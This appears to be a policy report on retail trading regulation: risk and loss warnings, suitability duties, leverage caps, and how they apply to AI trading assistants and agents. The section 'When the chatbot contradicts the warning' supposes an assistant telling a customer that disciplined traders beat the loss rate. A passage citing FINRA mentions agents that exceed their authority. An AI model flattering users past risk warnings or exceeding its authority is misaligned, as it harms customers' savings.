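Clearer warnings help people understand the risks. In *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) showed British internet users a made-up CFD product, first in a social media advert and then on a web page. Some saw warnings typical of the time and others saw proposed new ones. The new web-page warning improved people's answers on two of three measures of understanding. The new advert warning improved answers on only one, and made no difference if the web page also had the new warning.

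Requiring a full warning in every short advert may backfire. In *Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart report a series of experiments in which people looked for less information, understood the risks less well and chose less suitable products when each social media advert had to meet the rules on its own. Perhaps a brief warning makes people feel they already know enough.

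Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues ran three larger experiments for the FCA, reported in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (2022). In the first, with 6,618 people, they replaced the usual "your capital is at risk" with a bold warning, on a red background, that people could lose all their money. More people answered a question about the risks correctly, and fewer would have recommended the investment to a friend. Several versions of the new wording worked about equally well.

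The second experiment, with 4,008 people, combined a short list of questions and answers about the risks with tick boxes and other steps meant to slow people down. Most of the improvement in understanding came from the questions and answers, and the extra steps added little.

The third was about a rule that lets people buy some risky investments if they declare themselves wealthy or experienced. Only about 16% of people qualified, but over half of those who saw the standard form declared that they did. Asking people to write down their evidence reduced that share more than any other change, though it stayed well above 16%. This suggests that asking people to do something can work where a warning doesn't, at least when they are making a claim about themselves.

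Understanding a product better doesn't always make people more cautious. Wan and Lighthall (2022), in *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships*, tested a summary that American firms must give customers to explain the difference between brokers and investment advisers. People understood the difference better after reading it, and more of them chose a broker. The shift was larger among people who had learned more from the summary.

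Warnings can also put people off sensible investments. The *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) from TISA, a British financial trade body, describes an experiment in which adding long-run returns to a risk warning raised the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. TISA's members benefit when people invest more, but the point is reasonable. A warning suited to weekly options would be misleading on an index fund, so an assistant that handles both needs a separate warning for each.

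None of these experiments followed people trading their own money. The CFD percentage also may not deter the most overconfident customers, because they can accept that 76% of people lose and still expect to be in the other 24%. The sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' study barely changed their forecasts even after seeing their own past losses.

### Before and after 2018

Brokers reported a slightly higher share of profitable customers after the rule took effect. Golovtchenko (2019), in *Retail Broker Clients Profitability Reloaded*, compared 35 brokers' figures in July 2019 with those from a year earlier. The average share rose from 23.5% to 25.1%. The share rose at 17 brokers, fell at nine and stayed the same at nine.

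Much of the drop in the loss rate can't be credited to the warning, because leverage limits arrived at the same time. Peshev (2021), in *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment*, studied customers of EU brokers and found that using a large share of their money as a deposit on trades was among the biggest contributors to losses, so lower leverage alone could have reduced the loss rate. Golovtchenko also notes that many of the keenest risk-takers had moved to brokers outside the EU and others had become professional clients, so the figures no longer included either group.

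The loss rate is also a poor test of the warning, because the warning could prevent many losses without changing the rate. Suppose 760 of 1,000 customers would lose money, and the warning persuades 300 typical customers not to trade. Of the remaining 700, 532 lose money, which is still 76%, but 228 people have avoided a loss. To test the warning, a regulator would have to count the people who see it and decide not to open an account, preferably by showing visitors different versions at random.

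The number of individual derivatives traders in India fell by a fifth in the year to March 2026. But SEBI had also made the contracts larger and restricted weekly options, so the fall is weak evidence of the login warning's effect.

### Small losses and large ones

Brokers object that the percentage of customers who lose money counts someone who lost £1 the same as someone who lost £10,000. Under its compulsory warning, the broker Ayondo added that 70.1% of the customers who lost money had lost less than £100 (Kimberley, 2018, *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading*). Kimberley points out that £100 is less than a day's pay for the average person in Britain.

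This is a fair objection to the percentage, but Ayondo's statement doesn't show that the losses were small overall. Suppose 100 customers lose money, 70 of them £50 each and 30 of them £5,000 each. The broker can truthfully say that 70% of them lost less than £100, although the average loss is £1,535 and the other 30 customers account for 98% of the total. Ayondo did not say how much the rest of its losing customers had lost.

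Large average losses are common. *Risky business* (2026), by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reports that 133,674 retail customers lost money on contracts for difference (CFDs) in the 2024 financial year. Their losses totalled at least A$458 million, an average of about A$3,400 each. A loss of £100 can also be serious for someone who deposited only £100.

The best response is to publish the size of losses as well as the percentage of customers who lose money. The median loss would reassure people if most losses are small, and the loss that one customer in ten exceeds would show them how large losses can get. Brokers already have the data for both figures, because they must work out every account's result to calculate the percentage.

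### Rules on performance claims

The CFD rule makes brokers publish results that put customers off. Most other rules on performance only limit the good results a firm can advertise, so it can comply by publishing nothing.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how investment advisers advertise *hypothetical performance*, returns that no real portfolio has earned, such as back-tested or targeted returns. An adviser needs written policies designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely finances and aims of the intended audience. The adviser can assess this by type of investor and doesn't have to check each one. The SEC fined five advisory firms in 2024 for advertising such figures without the required policies, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026).

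The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures and event contracts, relies more on a compulsory warning. Trading advisers who advertise simulated results must say that the results do not represent actual trading and benefit from hindsight. In January 2024 the commission also issued a public notice titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*.

FINRA, an industry body that the SEC oversees, regulates brokers. Its Rule 2210 used to ban them from projecting returns in almost all communications with the public. In October 2026 the SEC approved a new exception for projected and targeted returns. As Almazora explains, a broker that uses it must have policies on who should see the figures, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of where the figures came from.

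An earlier draft also required brokers to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions and to state whether a projection was net of fees. FINRA removed both requirements because, according to its *Response to Comments* (2026), the general ban on misleading statements gives equivalent protection. That may be true in law, but an explicit rule on fees is easier to follow and enforce. A strategy projected to earn 10% a year before costs would lose 8% a year for someone whose trading costs are 18% a year.

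Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the association of American state regulators wanted brokers to show projections to retail investors only when recommending something, and to ensure that those investors had the expertise and resources to understand them. FINRA added neither condition. It expects brokers to keep projections away from the general public, but it doesn't limit projections to institutions and lets each broker decide which audience is appropriate.

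AI assistants could make that audience harder to define. An assistant talks to one customer at a time and can see how often that person trades. A broker might decide that someone with 500 past options trades is experienced enough to see projected returns, although experienced derivatives traders in India lose about as often as beginners. The new exception does not cover back-tests. Several industry groups asked FINRA to include them, but it declined for now.

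In a July 2026 notice, FINRA (2026) also proposed letting brokers decide, based on risk, which written material needs approval before it is sent. Rule 2210 currently requires a qualified supervisor to approve most written material before it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. Robinhood was among the many firms and groups that had raised concerns or made suggestions about the rule.

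The change makes sense for chatbots, since no supervisor could approve every answer before it appears. Firms would have to test and monitor the software instead, and would still be responsible for everything it writes. But FINRA found that 69% of the material new firms submitted in their first year between 2023 and 2025 broke the rules, compared with 10% of the material that firms submitted after they had started using it. That is a reason to watch new firms closely, and under the proposal they would still have to submit widely distributed material in advance for a year. The year would start with their first submission. It now starts when they register, and the average new firm waits 111 business days before submitting anything.

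### False claims about AI

Regulators can also act when a company lies about its technology. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases of this kind, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

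The SEC brought a similar case that October against Rimar Capital, which had made false claims about automated AI trading. In January 2025 the agency settled with Presto Automation over claims about its AI for taking drive-through orders. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising over $42 million by passing off manual work as AI. The alleged victims in the last two cases were the companies' own investors, not people who relied on an AI to trade.

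These cases deter companies from claiming to use AI they don't have, but customers can still lose money with an assistant that uses a leading model, even if the company says nothing false about it. Robinhood's line about tools once reserved for hedge funds contains no projected return, so the limits on projections hardly affect it. To judge that line, customers would need to know how other people with the same tools have done.

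### A model disclosure for assistants

Assistants could carry the CFD warning too, but it should also state how much users gained or lost and compare that with what they could have earned otherwise. Here is how it might look for a stock-trading assistant in a good year for shares, with invented figures.

| Past 12 months, after all fees | Users of the assistant | Similar customers without it | Index fund |
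|---|---|---|---|
| Share who lost money | 38% | 31% | None |
| Share who earned less than the index fund | 79% | 72% | Not applicable |
| Middle result | +3% | +4% | +8% |
| One in ten did worse than | −32% | −24% | Not applicable |

The second row is necessary because the percentage of users who lost money is a poor measure for stocks. In a good year, a company could advertise that 62% of its users made money, even though most would have made more in an index fund. For stocks, the most prominent line should therefore be the percentage of users who did worse than the fund. For betting, event contracts and CFDs, where people who don't take part lose nothing, it should be the percentage who lost money.

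"All fees" has to include subscriptions, data services and charges for using the model, as well as trading costs. For the average agent account at Robinhood, a $10-a-month data service would turn a 5% gain into a loss.

The comparison with an index fund should use the dates and amounts of the user's own deposits. If someone puts in $1,000 in March and another $1,000 in September, the calculation should assume the same sums went into the fund on the same days. Otherwise the fund's result would include returns from months when the user's money wasn't invested.

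Companies could improve the figures without helping anyone by leaving out people who quit during the year, or by giving away thousands of tiny accounts that hold an index fund. The rule should therefore count everyone who made at least one trade with the assistant and set a minimum balance. It should also require the worst-tenth figure in dollars, since percentages don't distinguish a loss on a $200 account from one on a $200,000 account.

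### Outside agents, new products and fair comparisons

A disclosure rule would require a broker only to report what happened to the money, not to supervise the agent, so it could apply even when another company built the agent. Robinhood keeps the money each customer's agent trades in a separate account, so it can calculate the results whether the orders came from ChatGPT, Claude or its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic would find this much harder, because they can't see most users' full trading records.

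Sellers of betting tips usually can't see their customers' accounts, but they could publish every tip with its time, the odds available at that moment, and the result of staking the same amount on each. Subtracting the subscription price from the total would show what a customer who followed every tip would have made or lost, though not what typical customers made or lost.

New products have no record of user losses. ESMA initially required new CFD brokers to state that 74–89% of accounts lose money, the range regulators had found across the market. In Britain, a broker that has made no retail trades in the past year must currently say that "the vast majority" of accounts lose money. A new assistant could likewise start with the loss rate for the type of product it trades, but it shouldn't be allowed to use a back-test instead.

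However, the British fallback ends with the broker's first retail trade, which is too early. A broker whose only customer won would report a loss rate of 0%. If 70% of users lose in the long run, a figure based on 50 users could easily be 13 points too high or too low, while with 1,000 users the error would usually be under three points. A minimum of several hundred users would be sensible. The record should also carry over when the company changes the model or renames the product, because otherwise the company could use an update to erase a bad year.

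Comparing users with non-users is the hardest part, because heavy traders may be more likely to choose an assistant. Matching users with non-users of similar age, account size and past trading would help, but a randomised trial would give a fairer comparison.

A trial that offers the assistant to a random selection of all customers would not measure its effect well while so few adopt it. If 0.5% of those offered it accept, and it lowers their returns by five percentage points, the group's average return falls by only 0.025 points, which is too small to detect. It would work better to take only people who ask for the assistant and randomly put some of them on a waiting list. Until a company has run such a trial, its disclosure should state that the gap in returns between users and non-users may not be due to the assistant.

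### When the chatbot contradicts the warning

An assistant's replies can weaken a fixed warning. A customer might read that 76% of accounts lose money and ask the assistant whether that applies to him. If it answers that disciplined traders with a clear strategy can do much better, it has told him what he hoped to hear and undone the warning. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a chatbot with a goal influenced people's investment choices more than written cards did, so the assistant's answer could well influence the customer more than the warning does.

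Companies can test before launch whether the assistant plays down the published figures. They could ask it several hundred questions, such as "Will I do better than most users?" and "I've won five times in a row, should I bet more?", and count how often it does. The tests should include long conversations in which the customer keeps pushing, and companies should repeat them whenever they change the model. Under FINRA's standards, a broker is already responsible for a misleading answer, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

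An assistant could also explain the figures better than a banner can. Hayes and colleagues found that questions and answers about the risks improved understanding more than tick boxes did, and a chatbot can answer each customer's own questions. If a customer asks whether the 76% applies to him, it could reply that most people who lost had also expected to win, and then show him his own results after fees.

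A warning at the top of the app doesn't help when an agent trades without approval, because the customer isn't looking at the screen when the agent places an order. The company would have to show the figures earlier, when the customer funds the agent's account and again when he switches approvals off. It could then send him a monthly statement showing his own result, the cost of the agent's trades and what an index fund would have earned.

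## Who owes a duty to check that the advice fits the user

A loss warning leaves customers to decide whether a product is right for them. *Suitability* rules give part of that job to the firm, which has to learn about the customer and recommend only what fits. Stockbrokers and financial advisers have worked under such rules for decades. But the rules mostly apply when a firm gives advice or makes a recommendation, and Robinhood says its assistants do neither.

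### What a suitability check involves

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with $40,000 in savings plans to retire in three years. She tells her broker that she enjoys taking risks and asks whether weekly options would be a good use of the money.

The broker first has to find out about the customer. FINRA's list of relevant details includes age, other investments, finances, tax position, aims, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. The broker also has to understand the product, including how often weekly options expire worthless and what they cost to trade.

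Then the broker has to decide whether the two match. Ross and Lo point out that advisers must assess a client's capacity for losses as well as willingness to risk them, so the broker can't rely on her taste for risk alone. She would have only three years to earn back a $30,000 loss, so the broker shouldn't recommend the options.

The broker also has to consider its recommendations as a whole, because a series of reasonable trades can add up to too much trading. American regulators use two measures of excessive trading. The *turnover rate* is a year's purchases divided by the average value of the account. The *cost-to-equity ratio* is a year's trading costs divided by the same value, which is the return the account must earn to break even. A turnover rate above 6 or a ratio above 20% usually suggests excessive trading. A trader who buys $600,000 of securities in a year, in an account worth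 $10,000 on average, and pays $1,800 in trading costs has a turnover rate of 60 and a ratio of 18%.

Robinhood's agent accounts may already average a yearly turnover rate of about 6. If half of the $1.6 billion in trades were purchases, customers bought $800 million of investments in about half a year while the accounts held roughly $250 million, which is a yearly rate of 6.4. Options may inflate the $1.6 billion, though. The yardsticks apply only to trades that a firm recommends, so they don't protect a customer who trades this much on his own initiative.

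### Four duties and their triggers

Suitability has several legal relatives, and they differ in what sets them off.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interest | US brokers | A recommendation to a retail customer about securities | Recommend only what it reasonably believes is in the customer's best interest, and deal with conflicts of interest |
| Fiduciary duty | US investment advisers | Advising on securities as a paid business | Put the client's interests first throughout the relationship |
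| Suitability | UK and EU firms | A personal recommendation, or managing the customer's money | Check the customer's aims, finances, capacity for loss and knowledge |
| Appropriateness | UK and EU firms | Selling a complex product without advice | Ask about knowledge and experience, and warn customers who have too little |

In the United States, Regulation Best Interest replaced the older suitability rule for retail customers in 2020. It applies when a broker makes a recommendation. If a broker recommends a fund in March and the fund becomes a bad choice in June, the broker generally doesn't have to tell the customer unless it has agreed to monitor the account. An adviser with an ongoing relationship usually has to tell the customer.

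The appropriateness test is much lighter than the others. A man with £1,000 in savings who has traded CFDs for years will probably pass, because he understands them, even though he can't afford to lose the money. Someone who fails gets a warning, but the firm may still let him trade.

British firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers whether or not they give advice. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for Britain's regulator, the FCA. *The Mills Review* (2026) argues that the duty is easy to apply when AI supports a human decision, but harder when AI makes thousands of small decisions over time. A customer's consent on the first day may not cover all of those decisions.

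### When a suggestion becomes a recommendation

In the United States, a broker's duty depends on whether a message counts as a *recommendation*, which no rule defines precisely. Regulators ask whether the message is a call to action and would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security. The more closely the message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, reports that regulators have stated that firms' obligations are the same whatever technology they use. A chatbot's suggestion can therefore count as a recommendation, just as an employee's can.

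In 2001, FINRA's predecessor published examples of what does and doesn't count as a recommendation on a broker's website, and they are also useful for assessing chatbots. A search tool that lets customers sort shares by their own criteria makes no recommendation. A tool makes one if it collects a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and then lists particular shares to buy. Software that analyzes a customer's activity and sends suggestions in response also makes a recommendation.

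By these standards, Cortex makes no recommendation when a Robinhood customer asks which large companies' shares are cheap relative to earnings. It probably would make one if it answered "What should I buy?" with three stocks chosen to suit the customer's portfolio. The covered-call example from Robinhood's engineers is harder to classify, because the customer chose the strategy but the software picked the options. Robinhood's statement that Cortex cannot recommend anything doesn't settle the question, because the test depends on what the message would lead a reasonable customer to do.

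SEC staff made a similar distinction in April 2026 for websites and apps that help people trade crypto assets that count as securities. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) explains that an interface may avoid registering as a broker if users control the terms of each transaction, even if it charges a fee for each one. It is more likely to have to register if it steers users, structures their transactions or has incentives tied to particular assets. An agent that chooses which shares to buy would have trouble meeting those conditions, though the staff's statement doesn't cover ordinary shares.

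### Newsletters and personal advice

Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation are not investment advisers. In the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from continuing to publish investment newsletters. He had lost his registration as an adviser after several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money.

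All eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for Lowe. The majority held that the exclusion covered his newsletters because they offered genuine commentary, came out regularly and were impersonal. Every subscriber got the same text, whatever they owned. The other three justices thought the Act did cover Lowe, but that using it to stop him from publishing would violate the First Amendment.

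A chatbot can come much closer to personal advice by asking a user about her age, debts and holdings, then writing an answer that nobody else will see. It also responds whenever she asks, perhaps minutes after a share has fallen, while the Court had in mind publications that appear on a regular schedule. The developer could reply that everyone gets the same software and that the user tailors the advice by typing in her details. That argument is weaker for a product that asks for those details in order to choose investments.

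Placing trades automatically makes the publisher's exclusion harder to claim. In 2006 the SEC brought a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher whose subscribers could have their brokers place its recommended trades automatically. The SEC treated Weiss as an unregistered adviser, and Weiss settled. A company that sells a stock-picking agent has a similar problem, because the user may not read the advice before the agent acts on it.

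### The rules applied to four assistants

If a man with $10,000 to invest hears that chip shares have fallen 8%, the protection he gets depends on which assistant he uses.

A broker's summary of why chip shares fell is not a recommendation. The broker must not mislead the user, but it doesn't have to ask whether chip shares suit him. If the summary adds that he owns too few technology shares and names two to buy, it would probably count as a personal recommendation in Britain and trigger the suitability rules. An American broker can also become an adviser if it charges specially for advice. Cortex comes with a $5-a-month membership, but that fee also pays for other benefits.

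With **a broker's own agent**, the duty depends on the user's instruction. If a user tells a Robinhood agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, the agent only carries out the user's decision. If the user asks it to build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers and turns approvals off, the agent decides what to buy and when. American brokers that take ongoing control of a customer's trading generally have to register as advisers. In Britain, a firm that manages someone's investments at its own discretion must check that they are suitable, even if nobody recommends anything.

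According to Roberts, Robinhood says acting on the agents' suggestions is like taking advice from the internet or a friend. The comparison has some merit, since the customer picks the model and writes the instructions, and OpenAI or Anthropic built the model. But a friend can't usually see the customer's holdings or place orders. Robinhood selected the models on offer, connected them to its trading system and advertises the result as institutional power. If the agent picks the shares, someone has exercised judgement on the customer's behalf, and it is hard to see why that someone should never be Robinhood. Roberts notes that legal liability remains unclear.

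Regulation Best Interest also covers recommendations to open a particular type of account. A broker that recommends that a particular customer open an agent account might therefore owe that customer a duty before the agent chooses any shares.

The comparison with a friend fits much better when **a user's own agent** connects to the broker from outside. The broker receives an order from its customer's software and may know nothing about the reasons for it. It still has to handle the order properly, but it hasn't recommended anything. A start-up that sells the agent for picking shares would probably count as an adviser. If the agent is a general program such as Claude or ChatGPT, perhaps nobody clearly owes the user a suitability check.

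The rules are even less likely to cover a general chatbot that only answers questions. In the United States, its developer could argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities. In Britain, the FCA distinguishes general chatbots from advice tools by what the company built them for, not by how personal their answers are. Two people could therefore receive the same portfolio from two programs, and only one of them would have any protection.

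Fatchett tested the FCA's position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the position deserves serious scrutiny. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills said that continuous, adaptive recommendations from a chatbot may start to look like regulated advice. The Mills Review also warns that referral fees and paid placement could give AI companies a commercial interest in what their chatbots suggest before any regulator has decided whether the rules apply.

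Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months of his July report. By October, the FCA was incorporating six of his recommendations into its existing work and urging AI providers to explain their chatbots' limits more clearly, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Clearer explanations would help users who mistakenly think they have protection, but those users would still be unprotected.

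### Questions for the SEC

On June 23, 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about trading agents (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order limits, trade approvals and transaction logs.

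The members of Congress were particularly concerned about brokers' disclaimers, including the warning that a broker may not guarantee that an agent's output is suitable. In their letter, they also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software. They asked for written answers by July 31, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any.

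Speaking about AI in general, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins calls it a mistake to think that the technology requires an entirely new regulatory regime (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He compares AI to earlier tools such as the telegraph and the ticker tape, and says that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

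That principle could be demanding. Robinhood arguably deploys the agents inside its app, so it would be responsible for their results. It is less clear whether the broker, the developer or the customer deploys an outside agent. One can agree with Atkins that the existing rules are good enough and still want the SEC to explain how they apply. The letter is mostly a request for that explanation, though its last question is whether Congress needs to change the law.

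### What FINRA has written about agents

FINRA has published more on agents than the SEC, but mainly about how brokers use them in their own businesses. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert describes the types of agent that FINRA's staff have seen or heard about from firms, from fraud detection to placing trades. He lists the risks that an agent may exceed its authority, lack specialist knowledge or pursue a badly designed goal in a way that harms investors, all of which would worry retail users too. He says the article creates no new requirements and that existing rules still apply.

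In its report for 2027, FINRA suggests much stricter limits for firms' own agents than Robinhood sets for its customers' agents, which exist largely to trade. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, lists the suggested practices, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

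Treating a brokerage's agent differently from a customer's isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a faulty agent inside a brokerage could affect thousands of accounts, while a customer's agent can lose only the money in one. But treating them differently for this reason protects the firm and the market better than it protects the customer, who may have put most of his savings into that account.

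British regulation makes it harder for firms to blame the software. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This helps customers of regulated firms, but not someone who follows a general chatbot's advice and places the order himself.

### Whether models can judge what suits a client

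A legal duty to check suitability would do little good if the assistant couldn't perform the check. Ross and Lo's April 2026 study of four OpenAI models is the most direct test of whether it can. Each model had to act as an experienced financial adviser and choose from 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, for each of 1,000 invented clients. The clients' age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently, so the researchers could separate the effect of each.

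Ross and Lo then built simple statistical models to predict each AI model's portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting how much GPT-4o, an older model, would put in shares, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4.

They summarised the results in a concentration score, which adds up the squares of the details' shares of the weight:

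concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The score is 1 if one detail decides everything and 0.1 if ten details count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, and nearly all of that came from risk tolerance, which contributed 0.88², or about 0.77. For GPT-5.4, risk tolerance contributed about 0.31.

GPT-4o would tend to put similar proportions of two clients' money in shares if both described themselves as aggressive investors, even if one was 30 with a high income and no debts and the other was 68 and owed more than she had saved. A suitability check exists largely to distinguish between such clients.

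Requiring the models to search the web had mixed effects. The weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's decisions about cash and savings fell from 82% to 42%, but its weight in GPT-5.4 Mini's decisions about shares rose from 54% to 63%. Searching also raised the average overlap between two clients' portfolios from GPT-5.4 from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The models almost never searched unless the researchers required it.

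The study shows that the models ignored a lot, but it has no measure of the right portfolio, so it doesn't show how much worse off their clients would be. Some emphasis on risk tolerance is sensible. Ross and Lo cite a 2025 study by Christian Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and considered the models' response to risk tolerance broadly appropriate. All four of Ross and Lo's models came from one company, and none was among those that Robinhood's agents offered at launch (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8). GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still.

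Human advisers may not fit their advice closely to clients either. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found that the risk in Canadian clients' portfolios depended more on which adviser they had than on their own characteristics, including age and risk tolerance. A model that gives everyone much the same advice might still be an improvement if the advice is to buy a cheap, diversified fund.

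The invented clients also came with complete profiles, whereas a real assistant has to get the details from a conversation. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot had misunderstood them tended to favour the less suitable shares. A firm could test for both problems before launch by changing one detail at a time. If a client's age goes from 30 to 70 and the portfolio barely changes, the assistant isn't usefully checking suitability.

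Other parts of the check are much easier to automate. Ordinary software, without a language model, can add up a customer's purchases and costs and raise an alarm when the turnover rate passes 6. This would work for every account, including those of customers who never asked for advice.

### Bets and event contracts

All of these duties concern investments. Regulation Best Interest applies if an assistant recommends a share option to a Robinhood customer, but generally not if it recommends an event contract on the next interest-rate decision, because most event contracts aren't securities. The customer may see both products in the same app.

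American futures brokers have to collect some information about individual customers, such as their income, net worth and experience, and warn them about the risks, but they don't have to decide whether trading suits the customer. FINRA's 2027 report covers event contracts for the first time. Almazora explains that it focuses mainly on the risk that brokers' employees will trade on inside information.

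Sportsbooks have to check customers' age and location, but they don't have to ask whether a bet fits their finances. FanDuel's chatbot can help a customer build a four-part parlay without finding out whether he has any savings.

The case for extending suitability rules to these products is that assistants have made betting companies more like advisers. A printed list of odds is the same for every customer, but a chatbot can look at a customer's past bets, ask what he feels like betting on tonight and suggest something to match. A company with enough data to personalise a bet usually has enough to see that the customer is losing heavily. It is also odd to stop a broker from recommending weekly options to a woman about to retire while letting a chatbot suggest ten event contracts a day to her.

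A suitability duty is hard to apply to betting, mainly because ordinary bets lose money on average for everyone. With a 4.5% margin, a customer without an edge loses an average of $4.50 per $100 staked, whether he is a student or a millionaire. That is a bad investment whatever his financial aims, so a suitability duty, taken literally, would stop companies from recommending bets at all.

That would be less drastic than it sounds, because customers could still choose their own bets. But many people enjoy betting, and some would miss the suggestions. If the duty counted enjoyment as a benefit, the company would have to judge whether a $20 parlay was worth the expected loss to a particular customer. The company would have a strong incentive to say yes, and regulators would struggle to prove otherwise.

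Cost and access are further objections. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills. A human review costing $100 a year would take 8% of the average agent account at Robinhood. Software could make the check much cheaper, but only if it can do it properly. Strict duties could also lead regulated firms to remove useful explanations, and their customers might turn to general chatbots whose providers owe them no such duty. Firms have already complained to Mills that they can't offer the personalised help that unregulated AI platforms provide.

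### Checking what people can afford to lose

Affordability checks test only whether the customer can bear the loss, so nobody has to decide whether a bet is suitable. Since February 2025, online gambling firms in Britain have had to look for signs of financial trouble when a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days. The firms search public records for bankruptcies, unpaid court debts and the like, but don't have to ask about income. In 2023 the government proposed deeper checks for people who lose £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days.

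Most customers would rarely reach even the lower threshold, since 85% of online bettors in the British research from 2018–19 spent less than £200 in a year. But the £150 limit applies to each company separately, so someone who deposits and loses £140 a month with each of five bookmakers loses £8,400 a year without triggering a check. Many bettors also resent having companies look into their finances, and some may move to illegal sites that don't check.

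In Baker and colleagues' study of American households, the damage from legal betting was concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. Affordability checks could find many of them. The checks wouldn't help a well-paid man who can afford his losses but believes that betting costs him nothing. That mistake was the larger source of harm among the unusually rich bettors Brown and colleagues studied, so affordability checks can't replace clear information about the odds.

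Brokers could adapt the idea for agents. At Robinhood, the natural time to check is when a customer moves money into the agent's separate account. A customer who moves $1,250 out of $50,000 is probably experimenting, but one who moves $20,000 out of $22,000 may be risking money he needs. The broker could ask the second customer what other savings he has before accepting the transfer.

The separate account limits losses only until the customer adds more money. A second check would be most useful when they refill the account after a large loss, because someone who could afford to lose the first $5,000 may not be able to afford to lose another.

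## Limits on leverage, inducements and persuasive design

Some rules limit how much retail customers can borrow, what firms can offer them for trading and how apps can steer them. Unlike affordability checks, these rules apply to every retail customer regardless of their finances. Europe tightened such limits in 2018, while the United States dropped one of its main limits on day trading in June 2026.

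### Europe's rules on CFDs

Along with the loss warning on CFDs, ESMA capped leverage, made brokers close losing positions early, protected customers from losing more than they had put in, and banned bonuses for trading. Some brokers had been offering leverage of up to 500:1. At that level, a customer with €1,000 can take a €500,000 position, and a 0.2% move the wrong way costs the whole deposit.

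The caps are lower for assets whose prices move more. ESMA aimed for about a 5% chance that a broker would have to close a position (ESMA, 2020). A broker must start closing positions when the money in the customer's CFD account, including gains and losses on open trades, falls below half the required deposit. Someone who puts €1,000 into a CFD on a share can take a €5,000 position. If the share falls 10%, the customer has lost €500 and is at the limit. The last column of the table assumes the customer has no other money in the account.

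| Asset | Maximum leverage | Largest position with €1,000 | Price move that triggers closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €30,000 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €20,000 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | €10,000 | 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | €5,000 | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | €2,000 | 25% |

Early closing doesn't help when a price jumps. If the share falls 30% overnight, the €5,000 position loses €1,500 before the broker can act. Under the European rules the customer loses the €1,000 and the broker has to absorb the other €500.

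The bonus ban covers cash and gifts. According to ESMA, brokers had offered holidays, cars and electronic goods, often on condition that customers deposit money or make a certain number of trades. The ban exempts information and research tools, so a broker could presumably still give CFD customers a free AI assistant that explains markets. An agent that places orders would be harder to classify as a research tool.

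ESMA went further with *binary options* and banned their sale to retail customers. These options pay a fixed sum if a condition is met, for example if a share is above a certain price at noon. ESMA's reasons included that customers lose money on average and that the seller usually profits when they lose. The second reason is weaker for event contracts on an exchange such as Kalshi, where customers can trade with each other. But ESMA's ban also covered exchange-traded binary options, and Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin closely resemble the banned products.

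Firms can also relabel a product to avoid a cap. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA reminds firms of their obligations under CFD product intervention measures* (2026) reports that ESMA told firms in February that perpetual futures probably fall under the CFD rules. Robinhood also plans to offer these futures.

### What the caps achieved

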